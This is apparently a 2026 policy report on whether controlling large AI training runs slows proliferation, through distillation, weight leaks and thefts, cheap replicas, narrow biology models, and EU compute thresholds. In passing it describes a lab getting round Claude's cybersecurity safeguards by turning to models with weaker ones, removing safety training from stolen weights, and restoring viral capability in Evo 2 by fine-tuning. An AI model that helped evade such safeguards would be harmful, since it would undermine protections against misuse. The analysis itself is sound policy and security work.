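When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Over the following months, American companies made their models harder to distill. Claude, for instance, now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, because the summary is less useful for training another model.

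Z.ai provides the best evidence of what happens when access gets harder. The company had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of 26 November. A person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new American limits on overseas computing threatened to push the release into 2027.

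This is weak evidence for the delay claim. The explanation comes from one anonymous source, who called the safeguards a partial cause, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could run late for many other reasons. If the company finished by the end of December, the safeguards delayed it by about a month. Z.ai also kept releasing models. On 23 November it published GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models three or four times the size. If that claim holds up, the release is evidence against the view that Chinese progress consists mostly of copied answers.

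Safeguards don't affect what student models have already learned. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can keep a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. Once Chinese companies publish models trained on Claude's answers, other developers can distill those models without ever contacting Anthropic. CNAS worries about this spread within China, but it isn't limited to China. If Anthropic's accusations are right, Nvidia's Nemotron may have acquired some of Claude's abilities indirectly when Nvidia trained it on Chinese models.

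Continued access to American models therefore matters for keeping up with the frontier, but much less for retaining a capability or passing it on to other models. If all access ended today, every Chinese laboratory would still have its current models to use as teachers.

### Keeping the strongest models back

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, to the general public, and says it has seen no attempts to distill either. A company can also sell a model but withhold some of the model's capabilities, as OpenAI has done with GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

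Z.ai's experience shows what the second approach can achieve. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to use Claude Fable to improve its own model's hacking skills. Fable has strong safeguards in this area, and Z.ai eventually gave up. But it turned to another American company's leading model for solutions and to the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly for grading them, because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Fable's safeguards gave limited protection because a less careful company sold a comparable model.

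Holding back individual functions has another weakness. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over between fields. Anthropic hasn't given figures, and the finding supports its case for tougher measures, but it fits the results from R1, whose small students improved at science questions after training on data that was nearly half maths. If the finding is right, a company that blocks hacking questions but sells the same model for ordinary programming still lets others copy some of the capability it wants to protect, which it could avoid by withholding the whole model.

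Restricting access to the best model has greater drawbacks, though. The company gives up most of the revenue from that model, and smaller businesses and independent researchers have to use the second-best one. Restrictions can also keep the model from defenders. A company can reduce this problem by giving selected security teams access, but it then has to choose them, and most of the organisations that attackers target won't be included.

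Restricting access also protects a capability only temporarily. Competitors may sell something similar, and the developer will usually want to sell the capability once it has something better. Meanwhile, Chinese laboratories can keep learning from the models still on sale. Restricted access can therefore preserve a lead of perhaps one generation, for as long as every leading developer is willing to forgo the sales.

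### Bills, sanctions and talks

On 22 April the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow it to sanction them. In his memorandum the next day, Kratsios promised milder steps, including sharing information with American companies and working with them on best practices, according to ASIS International. Lawfare found the promised actions underwhelming.

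Lambert fears that Congress will go too far. He doubts that lawmakers would ban open models outright, but thinks vague rules about models built on distillation could make it too risky for Americans to use Chinese ones. Academics and small companies rely on those models, and he expects that replacements people would adopt would take at least six months to build. He also thinks the Chinese companies would probably carry on regardless.

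On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened the companies directly, writing that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" where covert distillation amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to deal with. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not added any company to the list over distillation.

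Listing them might not achieve much. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat API access to a model as an item subject to export controls, so an American company might still be free to answer a listed company's requests. CNAS wants the president to close this gap with an emergency order barring American companies from serving designated distillers. The ban would cover Chinese laboratories from the start, while the middlemen who resell access would also face financial sanctions, which would extend to the laboratories if they didn't stop. The order would make it easier to punish a company after the American developer has identified it. But Anthropic already refuses to serve customers in China, and the difficult part is finding out who is behind an account.

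The Chengdu talks in July led to no agreement, but the pressure may have had some effect on Chinese companies. Reuters reports that developers have asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its answers begins. Beijing encourages distillation to bring cheap AI into factories, though it doesn't tell companies in its policy documents to use American models.

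The latest American measure targets compute. Since 19 November the Commerce Department has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Under guidance issued on 1 December, some operators that already do this must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that measures against distillation have an effect sooner, because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while limits on rented compute affect the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

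The reported delays fit his account. Safeguards against distillation seem to have delayed Z.ai by weeks. People familiar with Moonshot say it expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on data centres abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips.

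## Leaked and stolen model weights, from LLaMA in 2023 to 2026

A developer that keeps its best model from customers has little to fear from distillation, but somebody could still copy the model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites news stories about Meta's LLaMA and about a model from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu.

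### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and its licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta's paper on LLaMA gives 1.4 trillion training tokens for the largest model, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 65 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

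That is about a sixth of the compute DeepSeek later used to pretrain V3-Base, and anyone could now benefit from it by downloading the weights.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people were passing the files directly between computers, so there was no central copy to delete. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. Stanford published the training examples and code for Alpaca that March, and people with the leaked weights used them to make their own versions. In July Meta published Llama 2, a better model, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak gave the public LLaMA less than five months before Meta released a stronger model. It may have mattered more if it encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2, but we can't tell whether Meta would have published it anyway.

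In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had made it by further training Llama 2, which Meta had already released, so the leaked model also depended on Meta's training run. The posted files were a compressed version, but users soon converted them into a form they could fine-tune. Mensch suggested that the poster credit Mistral but didn't demand that the files be removed.

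Neither company could recall its model. Apparently the leaks came from outsiders who had received the weights legitimately, so nobody had to break into either company's systems. Preventing the training runs would have prevented the leaks, but so would giving fewer people a copy.

### What a thief gets

A stolen model immediately works as well as the original, and the thief needs no further contact with its owner. According to RAND, the thief needs only chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the design of the network), which they might be able to work out from the weights. RAND puts the cost of running a leading model at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens and cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. At $0.005 per thousand tokens, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output, about as much text as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base.

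The owner also can't supervise how a thief uses the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover customers using Claude in ways that might support biological weapons partly because it runs the model on its own systems. Anthropic could ban those accounts, but it can't ban someone running a stolen copy. The thief can remove the safety training, as with an open model. The thief can also read the full reasoning and word probabilities that companies hide from API customers, which makes a stolen model more useful for distillation than a paid account.

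Distillation gives a less complete copy than stolen weights do, as DeepSeek's student models showed, and collecting enough answers can take months. But a thief who has only the weights still lacks the training data and methods needed to train a comparable successor from scratch. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. That makes them hard to steal all at once but also hard to protect, since an employee can give away some of them in a short conversation. An intruder might get both the weights and the methods. The commentator thezvi reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through weaknesses in other companies' products. Staff messages may describe methods even if they contain no weights.

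How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on how long they would otherwise have to wait for a comparable one. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so stealing a model that has been on sale for six months may gain the thief very little. The thief gains more if the owner has withheld the model from the public, because competitors can't catch up by distilling it.

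### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. It sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level to match each group.

| Level | Attackers that the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
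| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Each level includes the protections of the one before. SL2 mostly means following good industry practice everywhere. SL3 strictly limits who can use the weights and what software they can use to do it, and SL4 isolates the stored weights much more thoroughly. The experts agreed fairly well about what ordinary hackers can do but less about what states can do, so the two highest levels are the least certain.

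The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's security level 3 (SL3). Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

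Anthropic's statements are broadly consistent with this. According to Gupta, the company conceded in an August risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. It said it was investing in better protections and didn't believe any leading developer had reached the level required. That concession is the strongest evidence here, because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

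Developers had also promised less than SL5. In his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, criticizes Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He says OpenAI's framework committed it to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both policies date from 2025.

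Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and because a company that spends heavily falls behind competitors that don't. Rosen warns that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to them, which could slow research. Nevo thinks protection against the most capable states is years away, and that a full-scale data centre secure enough to provide it would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably need government support. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of requirements for that level of protection.

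### Few known thefts

In April 2026, US senators wrote to nine technology companies to ask how they vet and monitor staff in sensitive roles and how many Chinese nationals have access to their model weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a letter for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click.

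Alper's Reuters story on a leading Democrat's letters to AI companies, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known thefts of weights. The small number of known thefts is only mildly reassuring. RAND says the most capable intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many of the security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company whose weights are copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft.

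The closest thing to a confirmed theft since then happened at Fireworks AI, the hosting company through which Cursor used Kimi K2.5. Hackers broke in twice in October 2026. The first breach reached some partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that on 24 October intruders got from an outside cloud provider into Fireworks' development machines and reached customers' datasets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data.

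None of these reports identifies the models. Fireworks mainly serves open models, whose weights are worth nothing to a thief because anyone can download them. But its customers' fine-tuned versions are private, and a thief who took one would benefit from all the compute its maker had added, which can be a lot, as in Cursor's large run on top of K2.5. No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of one of its main models, but the breaches show, as the LLaMA and Miqu leaks already had, that a developer's security also depends on the companies that hold copies of its work.

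Criminals often find it easier to steal access than weights. Greig cites Google's security researchers on "LLMJacking", in which hackers take over a company's account with a model provider and resell access to it. The fraudulent charges have exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million for some victims. But the thief loses access to the model if the victim cancels the stolen credentials.

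### Theft as a case for and against governing the run

Theft fits the argument for compute governance in one respect, because nobody can steal a model that was never trained. A government can also make security a condition of the training run. If every developer had to reach SL4 before training a model above some compute limit, none would fall behind competitors by spending money on security, which answers Nevo's second reason for weak security. The condition would have to apply from the start of the run, because copies of the weights are saved during training and a developer may not learn that the model is dangerous until it tests the finished version.

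But a run that meets every other condition still produces weights that somebody could steal. A regulator may have checked the developer's safety tests and limited who can use the model, but neither safeguard constrains a thief. Theft weakens the delay claim most, because fine-tuners and distillers usually trail the frontier by some months, while a thief can have a frontier model before its owner announces it.

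If new training runs stopped, the weights of existing models could still be stolen, and they would keep their value for longer. At present, a stolen model falls behind as soon as its owner trains a better one, but if nobody were allowed to do that, it would stay at the frontier.

### An example with assumed numbers

Nobody knows how likely a theft is, but even a modest risk adds up across several companies and years. Suppose five developers each have the same chance p of losing a leading model's weights in any given year, and that each developer and each year is independent of the others. Over three years the chance of at least one theft is:

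1 − (1 − p)^(5 × 3)

| Yearly chance for each developer | One developer over three years | Five developers over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 54% |
| 20% | 49% | 96% |

To keep the five-developer total to 10%, each developer would need a yearly risk of about 0.7%. Having fewer developers also lowers the total. With two instead of five, a yearly risk of 5% gives a total of about 26%. This is a point in favour of controlling large runs, since fewer permitted runs would mean fewer places to steal from.

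The assumption of independence is almost certainly wrong, because the companies use many of the same suppliers and much of the same software, and they face the same attackers. A weakness at one may therefore expose the others. In the extreme case, where every theft hits all five at once, a 5% yearly risk gives only a 14% chance of any theft over three years, the same as for a single developer. The expected number of thefts, counting each company's loss separately, would still be 0.75. The risks also change from year to year, because a company that discovers a break-in will improve its defences, and an attacker who goes unnoticed can take the next model as well.

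A stolen model may also stay with the thief. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep its copy secret, both to hide how it got in and to deny the model to its rivals. One more government would then have the capability, though it would need enough chips to use it widely. The LLaMA leak made the model available to anyone, so no government can control who has it.

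## Models trained from scratch at low cost, from GPT-2 replicas to puzzle solvers

A developer who trains a model from scratch doesn't need anyone else's weights, published or stolen. Training a frontier model this way is very expensive, but the cost of matching an old model falls every year, and a model that does only one job can be cheap from the start. Replicas of old models and single-task models are therefore possible counterexamples to the premise that every cheap route starts from the product of a very large training run.

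### GPT-2 in 2019 and 2026

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, such as automated fake news. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimates that training it took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000. The code in his nanochat project trains an equally good model on one machine with eight H100 chips. He reported in January 2026 that this took 3.04 hours and cost about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

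"Equally good" means a higher score than GPT-2's on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how Karpathy then brought the time down, with one contributor's help on the dataset:

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point |
| 2 February | 2.91 | Less precise but faster arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | More text in each training step |
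| 3 March | 2.02 | A different dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | Changes found by an AI research agent |

RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, lists a further record of 1.65 hours on 14 March, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price. The match with GPT-2 is only approximate, because scores vary by chance between identical runs. Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times, and three of the seven models scored below GPT-2.

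Better methods explain only part of the saving. The January run used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, while Epoch AI's database of models lists roughly 2 × 10^21 for the original, about 45 times as much. The remaining factor of 13 came from cheaper computation. A 45-fold reduction in computation over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. Progress was much faster in a contest to train an even smaller model. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. That is more than sixfold a year, but METR warns that training such a small model probably looks very different from training one with over 100 billion parameters.

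Bigger models have also become cheaper to match. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. More recently, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the largest training runs, compared two of Alibaba's open models in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute. Training the newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost around $1.1 million at the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier for DeepSeek's students.

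### How falling costs affect large and small developers

Pilz and colleagues derive their access and performance effects from a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

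Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fourfold a year, and a new capability costs $100 million today. A developer with $10 million to spend on a run can match it after about 1.7 years, and one with $1 million after about 3.3 years. But by the 3.3-year mark, a developer still spending $100 million can train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the three developers stay in the same order even though all of them have improved.

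The largest spenders may pull further ahead, because they have been raising their budgets faster than others and can keep some of their new methods private. They lose this advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps, and small developers have caught up.

If a certain level of capability is enough to cause harm, a small developer becomes a threat once it reaches that level, however far ahead the best models are by then. A better model helps only if someone can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think such defence could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model might find software flaws before a weaker one exploits them, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They conclude that overseeing the largest spenders addresses the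 most severe risks "at least for a time".

The model also implies that a limit on the largest training runs would slow the leading developers, but that small developers would keep catching up with what the leaders had already done unless governments also restricted research on algorithms.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

How much time oversight gains depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, and nobody knows this rate well. In a widely cited 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at about threefold a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Two analyses from December 2025 found faster rates.

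Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation used one training recipe at four sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of:

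e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The answer depends heavily on k. It would be 4 with the value from Llama 2 and 20 with the value from Llama 3.1. Allowing for other errors, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

MIRI used a more direct method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracked the least compute any model had used to reach that score, and measured how fast this record fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

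Much of the higher figure comes from models scoring at least 45, for which the method gives a fall of 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 reached that threshold first, using an exceptional amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with an estimated tenth of that compute or less, but the difference didn't come from a week of innovation. Without this threshold, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold. The analyst doesn't fully trust the headline figure and puts the true rate at about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 200.

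A critic commented on the post that results this scattered show the method is unreliable. The author had forecast that by September 2026 some model would score 65 on the Artificial Analysis index with a twentieth of the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 a year earlier. The critic's own forecast was about a thirteenth, so they disagreed more about the evidence than about the rate. Artificial Analysis has since rescaled its index, so later scores don't directly show which forecast was closer.

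The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficiently frontier developers turn compute into capability, while MIRI estimated how quickly others catch up. Catching up is easier because followers know that the capability is possible, may have read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because the training compute counted for those models doesn't include the teacher model's. MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will in practice use whatever models exist.

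The period MIRI studied also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which do better with little extra training but use more compute to answer each question. Part of the apparent saving is therefore compute that moved from training to use. Newer models may also do better because their developers trained them for the kinds of tests in the index.

The estimates depend on the method as well as the definition. Ho and colleagues tried nearly the same approach as MIRI and got a median of about tenfold a year, with results from 2 to 400. They put this result in an appendix and described it as less reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on some of the earlier estimates, also estimates about tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

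Agreement between sources can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates that imply compute requirements halve every six to eight months. But one of them is based on how fast the price of running models has fallen, and the cost of training them need not fall at the same rate.

### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time for a hundredfold fall is:

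years = log(100) / log(r)

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. At the chip speed and price used above, a run that size would cost about $140 million, a run of 10^24 FLOP about $1.4 million, and one of 10^22 FLOP about $14,000.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source of the rate | Years to 10^24 FLOP | Years to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
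| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Chips also deliver more computation per dollar over time. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling about every two years, and at that rate the $1.4 million run would cost less than $600,000 after 2.6 years.

On any row, a regulator who monitors only runs above 10^26 FLOP can no longer track the capability soon after it appears. To keep covering it at the sixfold rate, the regulator would have to lower the threshold sixfold every year. Within three years, the threshold would cover models smaller than DeepSeek-R1, and the regulator would have more developers to monitor.

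The last column is the least certain, because compute savings measured on large models may not carry over to small ones. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer matched the LSTM's performance with 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000 times less, though the experiments stopped at 10^18.

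If other innovations also help large runs more than small ones, the performance effect is stronger than the access effect, and the largest spenders gain most from each new idea. This would also help explain why progress on GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, has averaged only 1.7-fold a year.

### How much cheap training depends on larger models

A model trained from scratch can still depend partly on much larger models for its training text, as nanochat's $40 copy of GPT-2 does. Nanochat first used FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that Hugging Face selected with a filter trained on ratings by Llama 3 70B. In March it switched to Nvidia's ClimbMix, which draws on collections that include text written or rewritten by language models. That switch produced the largest single gain in the table of records.

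Larger models can also contribute ideas. The record of 9 March came from Karpathy's autoresearch, in which a language model edits the training code, runs the experiment and keeps the changes that work. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing it as "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 spent two weeks trying to improve the training of a small model, and Claude cut the number of steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. The price of a cheap run usually leaves out this kind of research. The two models used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $42,000 at nanochat's rate of $3 per chip-hour, almost exactly what GPT-2 cost to train in 2019.

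Alibaba also used distillation for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the low-compute model in MIRI's comparison, training it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. The 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP figure doesn't include those larger models' compute. Ho and colleagues concede in an appendix that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer used distillation, so their attempt to exclude distilled models was probably incomplete. But their results stayed similar when they put the excluded models back, which suggests that distillation isn't the main cause of the measured progress.

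A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that the findings would be less alarming for governance if followers catch up by distilling expensive models, because preventing an expensive run would then also hold back the cheaper models distilled from it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that distillation cuts the compute needed fourfold, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, and that the sixfold yearly reduction excludes distillation, as Ho and colleagues intended. The compute needed falls from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP in 2.6 years without a teacher, and in 1.8 years with one, because other improvements have to supply only a 25-fold saving. On these assumptions, lacking a teacher delays the follower by about nine months, or about fifteen if the yearly reduction is threefold.

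That supports the delay claim, but only for capabilities that no available model has yet.

### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

Some cheap models don't imitate an earlier system. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published the Tiny Recursive Model in *Less is More*. It has 7 million parameters, about a two-hundredth as many as GPT-2, and it solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In the paper's comparison DeepSeek-R1 scored 15.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.0%, though xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7%.

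The model keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. A network of only two layers reads the puzzle, the draft and the notes, updates the notes several times, and then revises the draft. The model makes up for its small size by repeating this cycle many times, using the same few parameters in place of a much deeper network.

Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which would cost roughly $900 at nanochat's hourly price. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, it can't have used much more than 10^21 FLOP. The model learned only from the puzzles, which Jolicoeur-Martineau multiplied by recolouring, rotating and reflecting the grids. It used no weights or answers from a language model, so control over frontier runs would have made no difference to it.

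The model is also much less general than its score suggests. It is trained on the worked examples for every test puzzle, though not on the final answers, and it learns a separate label for each puzzle. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the correct label with a blank or random one. A new puzzle therefore requires more training, whereas a language model can attempt it from a description. The same design does well at hard sudoku, but only after separate training on sudoku. The model solved only 8% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

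The result is still a counterexample to the strict ceiling claim, since a model not derived from any frontier model beat several leading models on a reasoning test. But it did so by specializing, and it has none of their other abilities. It can't read a sentence or write a line of code, and its 7 million parameters leave little room for the knowledge needed to do either.

### Biology models

The more worrying narrow models work on biology, where a single skill can be useful without general ability. Their training compute varies enormously:

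| Model | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Runs of this size that add up to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | Grid puzzles | at most about 10^21 | at least 100,000 |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 | 33,000 |
| Evo 2 | DNA sequences | 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 |

The figure for AlphaFold 2 comes from Epoch AI. Google DeepMind trained the model on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and placed in a public database. So AlphaFold 2 did start from other people's expensive work, but that work was experimental science, which a regulator would not detect by counting chips.

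Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although little was public about how it worked. The team knew that the problem was solvable and had access to the database DeepMind had used. Preventing DeepMind's run might have delayed the reproduction, but only a compute limit tens of thousands of times lower than 10^26 FLOP would have applied to that run.

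Evo 2 is a different case. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation with no connection to the ARC puzzles, released it with partners in 2025. It is a language model for DNA, with 40 billion parameters, and it learned from 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. The rule of thumb gives:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute was about half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, so a specialised model isn't always cheap to train. The run used more than 2,000 H100 chips, and a lower compute threshold for biological models could help a regulator notice a run of that size.

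Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and the finished model was poor at working with them. But the weights are public, and in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues found that fine-tuning on sequences from such viruses restored some of the missing ability. Someone who does that draws on all of Evo 2's training, so a specialised model can become the expensive source for cheaper ones in its field.

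Models of this kind might help someone design a new toxin or predict how a change to a protein or a virus would affect its behaviour. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues reported that, as an exercise, they had set their company's drug-design software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, none of which they made. Outside biology and chemistry, small specialised models can already recognise faces, imitate voices and steer drones.

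Making a weapon with the help of a protein model still requires someone to know which question to ask, judge whether the answer is plausible, obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. The model doesn't help with most of this, because it learned only about proteins. Other narrow models are limited in the same way. They are cheap to train when the task has a well-defined answer and there are plenty of examples to learn from. Breaking into a company's network or running a laboratory project requires combining many skills and adapting when something goes wrong, and so far developers have got that breadth only from models trained on a vast range of text.

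A general model could supply some of the missing steps by choosing the right specialised tool, running it and explaining the results to a user with less training. Controls on large training runs would then still affect how many people can use a biology model, even if they didn't affect who could build it. They would do little about a skilled team that needs only the specialised tool. For such a team, the more promising controls are on the most sensitive biological data and on companies that make DNA to order, which can check what customers request.

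## Laws that count the compute behind a fine-tuned or distilled model

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to identify the most dangerous general-purpose models by their training compute, so they had to decide whose compute counts when a developer builds on somebody else's model. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that deals with this, and the US Commerce Department wrote an export rule in January 2025 that it dropped four months later. The European and Californian laws count the compute behind reused weights, but none of the three now counts the training of a teacher model.

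### The European Union's threshold and its one-third rule

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the weights.

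An explanatory passage in the Act says the total includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more detailed. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Counts towards the total | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's weights | Training a teacher model used in distillation |
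| The earlier training of any weights the developer reuses | Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data, including examples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| | Failed experiments and safety tests |

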